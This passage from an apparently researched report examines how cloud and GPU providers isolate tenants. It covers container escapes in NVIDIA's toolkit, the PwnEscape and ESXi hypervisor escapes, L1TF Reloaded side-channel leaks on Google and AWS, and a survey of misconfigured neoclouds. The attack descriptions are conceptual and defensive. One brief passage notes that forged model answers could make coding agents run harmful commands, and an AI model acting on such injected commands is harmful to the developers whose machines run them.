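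The attack did not require changing paths, and Wiz defined the image in three lines. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to the toolkit's failure to restrict environment variables before starting the hook. It scores the flaw 8.8, compared with NVIDIA's 9.0.

The faulty hook handled compatibility libraries, as did the faulty mounting code of 2024. Operators who couldn't update immediately could turn the hook off. Some operators had avoided CVE-2024-0132 by using the Container Device Interface (CDI), which gave containers their GPUs without running the mounting code. CDI did not protect them from NVIDIAScape, and in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, only CDI users were affected.

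Operators had only two days to respond between NVIDIA's advisory on July 15, 2025, and Wiz's publication of the complete attack, whereas in 2024 Wiz had waited months. A CISA assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) records no exploitation, but it dates from July 18, so it can't show whether criminals used the attack later. Nanos and colleagues found the flaw still unpatched at GPU clouds in 2026.

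### New flaws in 2026

The toolkit was a target again at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026. IBM X-Force researcher "chompie" exploited it with a single bug and won $50,000 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). Another team failed to get its attack working in time.

NVIDIA published CVE-2026-24260, which may or may not be the contest bug, on July 1. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists the toolkit and GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected. Red Hat offers no workaround that meets its standards, so operators have to update. Amazon Linux operators had to wait until July 20, when AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026) announced the corrected package. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) shows an early assessment that found no exploitation but rated the technical impact "total".

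Researchers have broken the toolkit in three successive years, and three of the four published flaws come from the same kind of mistake. Each bug can be fixed, but the toolkit still uses a program running as root to handle files that a stranger arranged. A provider that runs strangers' images should expect another flaw of this sort and plan for what an attacker could do with it.

Containers on one host also share NVIDIA's GPU driver, part of which runs inside the operating-system kernel. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in its driver and its vGPU software, which divides a GPU among virtual machines. The driver accounted for 98 of them, including 63 rated high severity, and the vGPU software had at least one critical flaw. These counts are a poor measure of the danger to clouds because they include flaws that affect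 Windows drivers or may only crash a machine. Still, a container that uses a GPU must communicate with the driver, so a provider can't remove this risk by fixing the toolkit.

### What "37% of cloud environments" measures

SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that Wiz analysed more than 100,000 public cloud environments and predicted that about 37% could be vulnerable to NVIDIAScape. Other news reports were less careful and said that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. Wiz's headline for the 2024 flaw gave a similar figure, over 35%.

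An environment here is presumably one organization's whole cloud setup. If so, a company with an outdated toolkit on one GPU machine among thousands of other machines counts as much as one with outdated toolkits everywhere.

The figure also leaves out most of what an attacker needs to reach another customer. Besides a vulnerable toolkit on the host, the attacker needs a way to run an image there, and the host must contain another customer's work or a useful credential. Most companies in Wiz's sample probably run only their own employees' containers. Their main risk is that an employee downloads a malicious image or that an attacker tampers with the registry that supplies their images. Either could be disastrous for the company even if the isolation between cloud customers holds.

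The percentage could also understate the danger. A hosting platform with thousands of customers on shared machines might count as one environment, or might not be in the sample at all. For OMIGOD, Censys could scan the internet and count the machines that strangers could attack. A scan wouldn't work here because, as Wiz points out, a vulnerable host doesn't have to be open to the internet. The attacker's image reaches the host through the platform's ordinary service.

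Wiz's tests of CVE-2024-0132 on real services are better evidence that shared hosts were exposed. Wiz says it found several vulnerable cloud providers, and that in some cases the flaw let it take over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers. Wiz doesn't say how many providers it tested, so these results can't give a rate either.

### The same escape in two arrangements

Suppose a provider rents out a server's eight GPUs to eight customers, one each. It could run all eight customers' containers directly on the server, sharing one operating system and one copy of the toolkit. Or it could divide the server into eight virtual machines, each with its own operating system, toolkit and GPU. Suppose one customer then uses NVIDIAScape to escape from their container.

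In the first arrangement, the attacker becomes root on the machine that all eight customers share. They can read the other seven customers' files, including any model weights on the server's disks, inspect their running programs, and alter their models or the models' answers. They also get any passwords and keys the provider keeps on the host, which may be more valuable than the customers' files.

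Ben-Sasson and Riancho demonstrated this with CVE-2024-0132 at two providers. Replicate had encrypted its internal traffic after Wiz's first break-in, but they found the password for its central queue on the host. By logging in with it, they could have bypassed the encryption and again reached customers' prompts and the answers from both public and private models.

At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the host held a powerful Kubernetes credential, so an escape on one machine gave the researchers access far beyond the customers on that machine. They used the credential to list more than 700 machines in the cluster and to request a stored secret, apparently one belonging to Riancho's own test container. They concluded that an attacker could have obtained other customers' models, source code and secrets. They worked with both companies to fix the problems.

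In the second arrangement, the same escape gives the attacker root access inside their own virtual machine. If they rented that machine directly, they probably had root access already and gain almost nothing. In a managed service, the provider runs the virtual machine and the customer is supposed to control only the container, so the escape gives the attacker access to the provider's software and credentials in that machine. The other seven customers' files and programs are in different virtual machines.

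The second arrangement's benefit therefore depends on what those credentials can access. The damage is small if they work only for the attacker's own account, but if the provider has left a credential for the whole cluster in each virtual machine, the attacker can repeat the DigitalOcean attack without attacking the hypervisor. Even so, the toolkit flaws are much stronger evidence for Wiz's advice to put virtual machines between customers than the break-ins at Hugging Face and SAP were, because here the container itself failed.

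Without a credential that works across the cluster, the attacker needs a second flaw to reach another tenant, perhaps in the hypervisor or the vGPU software. This is considerably safer than a design in which one flaw is enough, but virtual machines can still fail. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes researchers reading a host's memory from a virtual machine on a live service. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that an intruder at a South Korean provider used a GPU driver flaw to reach a container, and that malicious code was later found on hypervisors.

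Providers still have a commercial reason to choose the first arrangement. Eight operating systems use more memory than one, and several small customers fit more easily onto one GPU if they are all in containers. A customer who sees only a web page for uploading a model may have no way to tell which arrangement the provider chose.

A frontier laboratory that rents whole servers does not share them with other tenants, so the toolkit flaws threaten its weights mainly when it runs an image from outside the laboratory. If an engineer tries a malicious image on a server that holds the weights, an escape gives the attacker control of the server and access to the weights, whether or not the server is shared. The laboratory can avoid this by testing outside images on separate machines whose service identities cannot read the weights.

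## Tests of virtual machines and shared hardware

An attacker who escapes from a container inside a virtual machine still has to get past a hypervisor. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to get past one in a bounty challenge, a hacking contest and a university experiment. They did some of this work on live clouds and some only on their own machines, so not all of it is evidence that real customers were exposed.

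### Vercel's million-dollar challenge

Vercel, which hosts web applications, sells Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code, such as programs that AI agents write. Firecracker, an open-source program from AWS, creates a microVM for each sandbox, and a container inside the microVM runs the customer's code. Vercel (2026) treats the microVM as the security boundary and the container as a convenience for developers. It assumes a hostile customer already controls everything inside the microVM, including its kernel.

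On August 18, 2026, Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to researchers who could break out of a sandbox within two weeks. The maximum reward for one report was $50,000, for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. The offer also covered ways around the firewall that limits what a sandbox can contact. Vercel paid nothing for escaping from the container into the surrounding microVM, or for pointing out suspicious code without a demonstration on a live sandbox.

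Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found the most serious flaw within three days, with an AI model doing much of the analysis. In *PwnEscape*, he writes that the flaw was the only finding Vercel rated critical and that he saw no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox. His team also reported a separate firewall bypass. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) relays a report that the escape earned the full $50,000.

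### A flaw outside the hypervisor

CVE-2026-99999 was a flaw in Linux's networking code, which handles the packets that a virtual machine sends. When Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced the discovery on October 3, he described it slightly inaccurately as a flaw in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines.

A packet includes a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damaged data. Linux often postpones calculating it and records where the calculation should start and where to write the result. For a packet from a virtual machine, the customer can supply these two positions. The host checked the packet's header, which holds its addresses and other delivery details, before calculating the checksum. A hostile customer could therefore make the host write the result into the header it had already checked, and the host then used the altered header.

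Most of the flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit involved a similar gap between checking something and using it. Here the gap was in a part of the system that customers comparing hypervisors would probably overlook. Firecracker emulates few devices, but a sandbox with internet access still has to pass its packets to the host.

### What PwnEscape did on live machines

On Vercel's live service, the flaw let a sandbox read the host machine's memory. The Hacker News reports that each outgoing packet could carry about 32 bytes of that memory (the length of a 256-bit encryption key), and that the sandbox could repeat this for as long as it kept sending packets.

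Vercel confirmed the leak but said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. This offers only limited reassurance, because a responsible researcher stops before reading other customers' data. A host's memory includes the memory of its virtual machines, so that data may well have been readable.

Yibelo demonstrated the attacks more serious than the leak only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Two packets crashed a host and every sandbox on it. He also gained administrator control of a host, but stressed that he was not claiming to have done so in any company's production systems. His second part, *Firecracker VM Escape*, published in November 2026, describes starting inside a Firecracker microVM and running code as root on the host. Firecracker kept running afterwards, so a provider watching only for crashes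 would have missed the attack. He again used a test setup, not a named provider's live service.

Taking control of Vercel's hosts would probably have required little beyond the laboratory work, since the leak worked in both places. The attempt might still have failed, because it requires finding particular pieces of software in a host's memory, and these can differ between versions. Trying it on the live service could also have crashed other customers' sandboxes.

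Vercel is an AWS customer, and its hosts are bare-metal servers that run no AWS hypervisor. An attacker who took over one of these hosts would have been on a machine shared with other Vercel customers, but still inside Vercel's AWS account. PwnEscape therefore broke the separation between Vercel's tenants but not the boundary between AWS accounts.

Vercel argues that almost every large cloud uses the same layer of the Linux kernel to separate customers, so the danger extends well beyond its own service. Yibelo says Vercel found and notified other affected providers. Vercel's argument is strongest for companies that pass customers' packets through an ordinary Linux host. It may be weaker for AWS's own virtual machines, because AWS moved their networking onto separate cards.

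### A deliberately partial fix

Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the fix, which stops the kernel from acting on a checksum note that points into the header. The fix checks for such notes at five places in the networking code. Tsirkin calls it "a defence in depth measure". It does not include a fuller check at the point where packets enter the kernel.

The five checks block the attack that Yibelo reported. But if another part of the kernel uses the same kind of note without a check, a related attack could still work. NVIDIA's first toolkit patch failed in a similar way. A check at the entrance would protect every later step, including those nobody has examined yet.

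The kernel's maintainers scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10. They classified the attack as "local", which means the attacker must already be running code in a virtual machine. That requirement is an obstacle on a company's private server, but cloud providers sell this access to anyone with a payment card. As of mid-October, there was no sign of a real attack.

### From one VMware guest to another

Pwn2Own, the contest where researchers twice broke NVIDIA's toolkit, also offers prizes for attacks on hypervisors. Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* set a prize of $150,000 for an escape from VMware ESXi, a hypervisor that many companies run in their own data centres. A contestant could earn $50,000 more by running code on the host and then inside the operating system of a second virtual machine on that host.

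On May 16, 2026, Nguyen Hoang Thach of STARLabs SG did both and won the full $200,000. Childs describes the cause only as a memory-corruption bug, an error that lets a program damage memory it should leave alone. The attack is the most complete demonstration in this section of one tenant's virtual machine attacking another's, because PwnEscape's published results reach only the host. But the second "tenant" was the contest's own machine, and no cloud provider was involved.

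The attacker needed administrator rights in the first virtual machine, according to VMUG, a VMware users' group that advertised a talk about the flaw. Cloud customers normally have those rights on the machines they rent. Before the talk on July 16, VMUG also said that the flaw had no CVE number or patch. A company hosting unrelated customers on one ESXi server therefore had no update to install at that point, and its main protection was that the contest's rules kept the details secret.

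Thach had escaped from ESXi before. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) VMware ESXi VMXNET3 Integer Overflow Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) credits him with a flaw, reported in May 2025, in VMXNET3, the virtual network card that ESXi gives its guests. VMXNET3 did not properly check data from the guest before allocating memory for it. Like PwnEscape, the flaw began with networking, which nearly every virtual machine needs. VMware has since fixed it.

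These escapes are still hard. Nobody had exploited ESXi at Pwn2Own before 2025, and on the day Thach won in 2026, Giuseppe Calì of Summoning Team could not get another ESXi attack working in the time allowed. Contestants prepare their attacks in advance, so a quick success on stage may have taken a great deal of earlier work.

The contest is a weak guide to the security of the three largest clouds. AWS and Google build their hypervisors on KVM but add their own defenses. The contest offered $250,000 for a successful attack on Microsoft's Hyper-V, but the target was the version that runs on Windows 11, and the bonus for reaching a second virtual machine did not apply to it. A successful attack on that version would be worrying for Azure but would not show that Azure's servers had the same flaw.

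### L1TF Reloaded: reading a neighbour through the processor

Virtual machines on one server also share its processor. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts that work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the data it fetched stays for a while in a cache, a small and very fast memory on the chip. An attacker can't read the cache directly but can often work out what it holds by timing memory accesses. Researchers disclosed the first well-known attacks of this type, Spectre and Meltdown, in 2018.

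Cloud providers have since added many defenses, and some experts doubted that such attacks were practical outside a laboratory. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, tested whether they were practical on Google Cloud and AWS, using L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a flaw in older Intel processors that both companies had dealt with seven years earlier. L1TF lets a virtual machine read data at any address in the host's memory, provided the data is in the cache of the core the virtual machine is running on.

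The complete software fix is to turn off a hardware feature that virtual machines rely on for speed. Providers thought this would slow the machines too much. Instead, they clear the cache at certain points before a virtual machine resumes, and they don't let two customers' machines use the same core at once, so another customer's data should no longer be in the cache when an attacker looks.

These defenses left a gap, because the hypervisor can run on one half of a core while the attacker's virtual machine runs on the other. The researchers found a place where the hypervisor looks up an item in a list at a position the virtual machine chooses. The hypervisor checks that the position is valid, but the processor may predict that the check will pass and fetch data from far outside the list. This is "half" of a Spectre flaw, because it brings a secret into the cache without revealing it, and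 engineers had considered it harmless. But the attacker could make the hypervisor fetch almost any data in the host's memory, and then use L1TF to read that data from the cache.

Hertogh and colleagues call the hypervisor a confused deputy here, a term other researchers applied to Google's Apigee and AWS's storage. Google tried to remove every instance of this code pattern from KVM in 2020 but missed this one. The pattern is so ordinary that a search is unlikely to find every copy.

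### Why Google's customers were exposed and AWS's were not

The researchers rented whole servers from Google's and AWS's production fleets, so the only virtual machines at risk were their own. They had permission, but used ordinary customer accounts and received no inside information. Google and AWS confirmed that these dedicated servers have the same hardware and software as shared ones, so the experiment is strong evidence about the live clouds.

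| | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Type of machine tested | N1 | C5 |
| Share of bytes read correctly, at about one byte per second | About 50% | About 95% |
| What the attacker could read | The host's memory and other virtual machines' data | Information about the host, including which virtual machines it was running |
| Secret taken from the victim | A web server's private key | None |
| Main defense against the attack | Address Space Isolation, added in response | Removing customers' memory from the hypervisor's view, already in place |

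The leak was more accurate on AWS but yielded much less data. On most systems, a hypervisor can address the memory of every virtual machine on the host. AWS had removed customers' memory from what its hypervisor could address, so the attacker could not make the hypervisor fetch it. On Google's machines, an undisclosed defense made many readings wrong, but the researchers got around this by checking their results and backtracking after errors.

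On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the complete key, in an average of 14.2 hours. The time varied mostly because one early step took anywhere from half an hour to three days. After finding the web server in the victim's memory, the attacker needed about 24 minutes to copy its key. The researchers then repeated the attack while other virtual machines put heavy loads on the physical server's memory, disks and network. All ten of those attempts succeeded, in an average of 15.2 hours.

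Neither company detected anything during several months of testing, although Google had been monitoring for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. The absence of such attacks from a provider's logs would therefore have been weak evidence that nobody had tried one.

The researchers rented whole servers, which let them place the attacker and the victim on the same one. A criminal after one company's secrets would first have to get onto that company's server, which Microsoft says is very hard on Azure. This obstacle would not apply to a criminal willing to attack any customer who happened to share the server.

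### How the two companies replied

In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi told customers that their data was "not at risk" and that they did not need to do anything. VUSec, the research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam that developed the attack, agrees that AWS customers' data was not at direct risk. But it says the attack weakened AWS's security, because information about a host can help an attacker exploit a second flaw there. The researchers did not check whether customers' data could leak from other places in AWS's hypervisor, such as its input and output buffers.

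Google accepted that the attack directly threatened its customers and paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest award its cloud bounty programme had made. Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) quotes Google as saying that it had applied fixes to the affected systems. Both companies installed the researchers' correction to the faulty lookup. Google also introduced Address Space Isolation on its affected servers. With this defence, the hypervisor normally works with a view of memory that leaves out sensitive data, and switches to the full view only when it has to.

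AWS did better than Google because its defense worked against an attack that its designers could not have known in detail. Correcting the one lookup would have stopped only this version of the attack. VUSec doesn't want readers to conclude that either company's security was lacking. It credits both with actively encouraging the research, and thinks that providers with closed security policies put their users at more risk. That is a fair point about openness, but Google's customers were still exposed, unlike AWS's. The researchers did not attack Azure or any smaller cloud, some of which may also have older processors.

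Hertogh and colleagues found that 4 of the 10 general-purpose Intel machine types AWS offered might use affected processors, compared with 4 of Google's 20. The number of vulnerable servers is unclear, because an old type could account for many servers or very few.

A laboratory that rents whole GPU servers shares them with no other customer who could read its memory this way. It is more exposed on the small, cheap machines that support a large system, such as those that schedule jobs or copy files. One byte per second is too slow for copying a large model's weights, but a credential that can read the weights file could leak in a few hours or less. Short-lived credentials would help less than the 14-hour average suggests, because the attacker spends most of that time preparing and copies the secret at the end.

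According to SecurityWeek, the researchers argue that people underrate these attacks because an attacker must first run code on the victim's computer, but public clouds let any customer do that. Researchers have kept finding such processor flaws, including one in AMD's chips in 2025. Running the hypervisor on separate cores from customers' virtual machines would stop all attacks that read data within one core, though nobody has reported how well this performs with many virtual machines on a server.

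### Shared processes and used disks

Cloudflare Workers, a service for running small programs close to a website's visitors, isolates customers less strongly than virtual machines do. It can run many customers' programs in a single process, where the JavaScript engine keeps them apart. A Spectre attack published in 2026 leaked data from one Worker to another at up to 12 bits (1.5 bytes) per second, slightly faster than L1TF Reloaded. At that speed, an attacker who has found a 256-bit key could read it in about 21 seconds.

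In September 2026, Cloudflare disclosed that its container service could give a customer disk blocks that still held data from other customers' deleted containers. Exploiting the flaw required no attack on a processor or hypervisor. Deleting a file or a disk usually only marks the space as free, and the old contents stay until something overwrites them. To prevent such leaks, a provider has to erase the space, return zeros for any block that the new customer hasn't written, or encrypt each customer's disk with a separate key and destroy the key when the disk is deleted.

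An attacker using leftover data does not need to be on the server at the same time as the victim, but has little choice about whose data turns up. If a company runs its own model in such a container, the leftovers could include the model file, in much larger pieces than a processor leak would provide. Encrypting the weights before storing them would help only if the container never wrote a decrypted copy to its disk.

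### Comparing containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

Providers that run untrusted code can also use a user-space kernel, an option between a container and a microVM. It is an ordinary program that handles most of the requests a container would otherwise send to the host's kernel. Google's gVisor is the best-known example. This gives the container's code much less direct contact with the host's kernel, though the user-space kernel must still send some requests to it.

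*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five products that use these three designs. It covers how much of the host an attacker can reach, what information leaks, how well defenses combine, past vulnerabilities, patching speed, and automated testing of the underlying software. The architecture differs clearly between the three designs but little between products that share a design. Judged by architecture alone, choosing a microVM over a container therefore changes the risk more than choosing one brand of microVM over another.

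Every one of these designs has failed because of software next to it:

| Design | What customers' code can send requests to | A flaw that got around it |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, directly | NVIDIAScape, in the toolkit that sets up GPUs |
| User-space kernel | A substitute kernel, which makes fewer requests of the host | CVE-2024-0132, in the same toolkit, which exposed the host's files |
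| MicroVM | A hypervisor, a few virtual devices and, through them, the host's networking code | PwnEscape, in that networking code |

A count of the vulnerabilities published under Firecracker's own name would miss PwnEscape, because the faulty code is in Linux. The study warns that none of its six measurements is enough to judge a product. The microVM is still the strongest of the three designs against a hostile customer, because an attacker who takes over the kernel inside it still has not reached the host.

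Patching depends on the product as well as the design. *AI Code Sandboxes* emphasizes each product's "pin policy", its rule for which version of the underlying engine it stays on. Staying on one version avoids unexpected breakage but can leave a known flaw in the product for months after the engine's developers have fixed it. Even a prompt engine update would not have stopped PwnEscape, which required Vercel and other providers to fix the kernel on the hosts. A customer who can see only the inside of a sandbox cannot directly check whether a provider has done this.

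## A survey of GPU clouds in 2026

A customer can check some of a provider's patching by renting a machine and inspecting its software. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, did this between April and July 2026 on 32 clusters from 25 providers, most of them neoclouds. It published the results on August 30 in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, by Nanos and colleagues.

Outside researchers have had less reason to test neoclouds than the big clouds. Google and Microsoft offer rewards of up to six figures for reporting flaws, but Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for reports. The others offer at most a contact address.

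### How SemiAnalysis tested

The providers supplied the clusters, knowing that SemiAnalysis would rate them. The testers had the same access as an ordinary customer, and they interviewed providers and customers about parts of the design that a customer can't see. Much of the work was simply comparing the versions of drivers, container software and firmware with the oldest versions free of known serious flaws, then checking how the provider had set up its networks, storage and dashboards.

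Nanos and colleagues looked only for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. They wrote most of their test attacks by hand or with open-weight AI models because the leading closed models kept refusing to help.

The results vary in strength. An old version number shows that a flaw is probably present, but not that an attacker could exploit it on that system. In several cases the testers saw the names or usage figures of real customers. They ran code on another tenant at only one provider, and that tenant was a second account of their own. They reported every finding, and before publishing they either checked the fix themselves or had the provider confirm it in writing.

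### Running code on another tenant

The worst case was at a provider that used vCluster, an open-source program that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. These virtual clusters all ran on one real cluster, and the tenants shared its machines and parts of its control plane.

The testers first noticed that they could see details of other tenants, such as the names of their workspaces and the hardware they were using. That would have been a minor leak, but it made them look further, and they found three more problems:

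- **Old software:** everything on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including NVIDIA's GPU Operator.
- **Open internal network:** the provider had not properly enforced a "default-deny" policy, which blocks connections between programs unless somebody has allowed them.
- **Exposed agents:** each machine's kubelet, the agent that starts and stops containers there, had an address that anyone on the internet could contact.

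These weaknesses gave the testers three ways they could have stolen another tenant's credentials or run code on its systems. They built one of these attacks in an afternoon and used it against their own second account. All three were possible because the provider had neglected several routine tasks, and none required a new flaw in a hypervisor or processor.

One of the neighbours on that cluster sold access to open AI models, partly through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many model providers. The users' prompts were at risk, though a thief would have gained little by copying weights that anyone can download. An attacker might also have been able to change the models' answers, as Wiz showed at Replicate. Nanos and colleagues worry most about coding agents that run commands without asking. A forged answer could include a harmful command for the agent to run on the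 computer of a developer who has no contract with the cloud provider and may never have heard of it.

The provider needed several reminders over a few months before it fixed the problem, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

### vCluster's reply

The company behind vCluster responded in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). It said the provider had gone against vCluster's documentation, which tells anyone who needs strong isolation to use Private Nodes, where each tenant has its own machines. The provider had used Shared Nodes, which vCluster considers acceptable only inside one organization. Separate control planes don't help if two tenants share a machine and one of them escapes from its container.

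This is right about the design but perhaps a little hard on the provider. Private Nodes, the recommended option, became generally available only in August 2025. If the provider's copy of vCluster was as old as the rest of its software, that option did not exist when it built the cluster. The provider could have moved to Private Nodes later, or given each customer a separate Kubernetes cluster from the start, as CoreWeave does. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) explain in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that CoreWeave once used a similar shared design and abandoned it because of container escapes. But vCluster says the replacement took CoreWeave years and a big team, which many smaller providers don't have.

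vCluster gains from the argument, since it sells software for running Private Nodes. SemiAnalysis's criteria also recommend the product by name, asking for "vCluster or similar isolation" according to vCluster's *AI Cloud Providers · ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide*. Even so, the company worked with the provider on a new design before the article came out, and it had no obvious reason to confirm a misuse of its own product that hadn't happened. Its reply is the best outside support for any case in the survey.

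### One key for every customer's measurements

Another provider's monitoring dashboard showed the testers their own four servers and one that belonged to another customer. The provider corrected the display, but Nanos and colleagues then found that the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every customer's logs and measurements.

The testers could use the key directly to see records from banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where they were testing. The records showed how busy each customer's GPUs were, how much data was in each folder, what the projects were called and how many requests the customer's AI models were handling. Some customers were resellers, and the records included their customers too.

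Like the master key in CosmosEscape, this credential worked across the whole platform, but it was much less powerful because it gave access only to monitoring data. A thief could not have copied a model with it, but could have used it to plan a theft by learning who was running large jobs, where the big files were and which tenants had left administration pages open. SemiAnalysis says the provider patched the problem within a week.

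### InfiniBand partitions

On Ethernet, a provider can separate tenants by setting up virtual networks in the switches. InfiniBand uses partitions instead. A central program gives each server's network port a list of partition keys, or P_Keys, and two servers can communicate only if they share a partition. A default partition normally includes every server, so the provider must create a private partition for each tenant and also remove the tenant from the default one.

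One provider gave the testers their own partition but left the default one active. A single query with a standard diagnostic tool returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, and some of the names identified other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider to delete the default key and change the SA_Key, which protects the network's directory.

At another provider, the testers' four servers belonged to both a private partition and the default one. The servers could not contact each other, as they should have been able to, but they could list 80 nodes on the network. The provider had also not set an M_Key, which stops a server from changing the configuration of network devices. It said it had hurried to hand over the machines and hadn't finished setting up the cluster. It also had one login key with administrator access to every server in the cluster, so anyone who stole that key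 would have had the same access.

Someone who can list a server can't necessarily read its memory. InfiniBand lets servers read each other's memory directly, which is part of why it is fast, but further keys protect that memory, and the testers didn't try to get past them. Partitions are supposed to stop a stranger from getting close enough to try. Patel and colleagues warn that an attacker could hijack a network whose management keys are missing, and they partly blame NVIDIA for publishing so little about how to set them.

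*How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reported this kind of mistake at two companies, FPT Smart Cloud of Vietnam and Ori, now part of Radiant. Both had misconfigured their P_Keys and SA_Keys when SemiAnalysis tested them in autumn 2025. At FPT, the testers could see every other customer's endpoints. SemiAnalysis has not said whether either company was involved in the two cases in the August article.

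After the earlier report, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword its sentence about visible endpoints. The team said the wording could hurt the brand and engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis corrected the month of the test but kept the finding. Nanos and colleagues describe this as a follow-up to their InfiniBand cases, so at least one of those cases may date from 2025 rather than from the four months of testing in 2026.

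### NVIDIAScape, a year after the fix

NVIDIA fixed NVIDIAScape, the container escape that uses a setting in the image, in July 2025. Nanos and colleagues found that it still worked at multiple providers in 2026. Their test image escaped its container and gained root on the underlying machine, which was a virtual machine. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so a hypervisor still separated the escaped code from other customers on the same hardware.

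The article's opening summary lists breakouts from both containers and virtual machines, but the detailed account describes no escape from a virtual machine. The survey is therefore better evidence about containers than about hypervisors.

Big providers had old software too. Azure's Kubernetes service passed the checks for runc and NVIDIA's toolkit, but its NVIDIA driver was too old in both environments SemiAnalysis tested. An unnamed Bronze-rated provider failed all four checks in a similar comparison, and its version of Docker had a flaw that could let a malicious container run code as root on the host.

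Only a handful of the neoclouds surveyed tracked security bulletins automatically. Most patched on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often, which is too slow when details of an attack are published within days of the fix, as they were for NVIDIAScape.

### The computer inside the network card

NVIDIA's recommended design for AI clouds uses its BlueField cards, which it calls data processing units (DPUs), to connect servers to the outside network, speed up storage and keep tenants apart. In 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that only the most advanced operators, including CoreWeave and the largest clouds, were using DPUs for tenant isolation.

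A DPU keeps the firewall rules on a separate computer, so a tenant with full control of the server shouldn't be able to delete them the way Wiz's researchers did in ChaosDB.

However, BlueField cards come in "host-trusted" mode by default, which assumes that the operator can trust the server's administrator, as in a company's own data centre. On a bare-metal cloud, the administrator is the tenant, whom the card is supposed to restrain. In host-trusted mode, the server has a private connection to the card's processor, which an administrator can use to restart the card or install a new operating system on it. "Zero-trust" mode closes this connection, and the card appears to the server as an ordinary network card.

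Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers for the open connection and found it on at least one host. That sample is too small to estimate how common the mistake is, but it could be widespread because a provider makes it by leaving the default unchanged.

A tenant who could use this connection might change the rules that separate it from its neighbours, or attack whoever rents the server next. For example, a tenant could rent a server for a day, put altered software on the card and return the server. The provider would erase the disks and reinstall the operating system, but the altered software would remain in the card's own storage. The server would look new to the next customer, but their network traffic would pass through the altered card.

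The testers did not demonstrate this attack or report finding an altered card. The danger follows from how the cards work, and NVIDIA's instructions describe installing a card's software from the host. To prevent the attack, a provider has to use zero-trust mode, and for extra safety it should reinstall the card's software and firmware between customers. Some neoclouds do far less. The provider that misused vCluster did not even reinstall software on its servers when it moved them between tenants.

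### What would matter to a laboratory on bare metal

A frontier lab that rents whole servers and runs its own Kubernetes cluster avoids some of these problems, but not the ones in the network and hardware around its machines.

| Finding | Would it matter on bare metal? |
|---|---|
| Shared Kubernetes control plane | No, if the laboratory runs its own |
| NVIDIAScape | Only if the laboratory runs a malicious image itself |
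| Monitoring key | Yes, if the provider collects measurements. It reveals activity, not weights |
| InfiniBand partitions | Yes, if other tenants use the same network |
| Provider's login key | Yes, unless the laboratory removes it from its servers |
| Open management network | Yes |
| Weak storage permissions | Yes, if the weights are on the provider's storage |
| Network cards in host-trusted mode | Yes, more than on virtual machines |

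The cards are the most worrying item for a laboratory because bare metal gives every tenant the administrator rights needed to tamper with them. Weights often travel from the provider's storage to the server through such a card. A card with altered software could copy the weights unless the laboratory encrypts them before they leave storage and decrypts them only on the server.

The management network links small controllers that let the provider's staff restart or reinstall a server even when it is switched off. Nanos and colleagues found that tenants could reach some of these networks, and that some storage servers didn't properly enforce who could use which volume. Such a storage flaw is probably the most direct way to get a file of model weights, but it is among the findings they describe least, and they list it only as a way to see other tenants' metadata.

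A laboratory can test for some of these faults itself. Ordinary diagnostic tools revealed the InfiniBand faults, and an engineer could run them on the day the cluster arrives. Patel and colleagues advise customers to write network isolation and the various InfiniBand keys into their contracts. A laboratory big enough to rent a whole cluster can also insist on having the GPU network to itself, so that a forgotten default partition exposes it to far fewer outsiders. It would still have to rely on the provider's word or an inspection to learn what was done to the cards before delivery.

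### Do most neoclouds have these faults?

The article's evidence consists mainly of individual cases. Nanos and colleagues write of "multiple providers" or "at least one" host, and seldom say how many of the 25 had a given fault. They name no provider for any of the cross-tenant findings in the August article. This protects customers of a provider whose fix may be incomplete, but readers can't tell whether the worst cases came from companies with a large market share or from very small ones.

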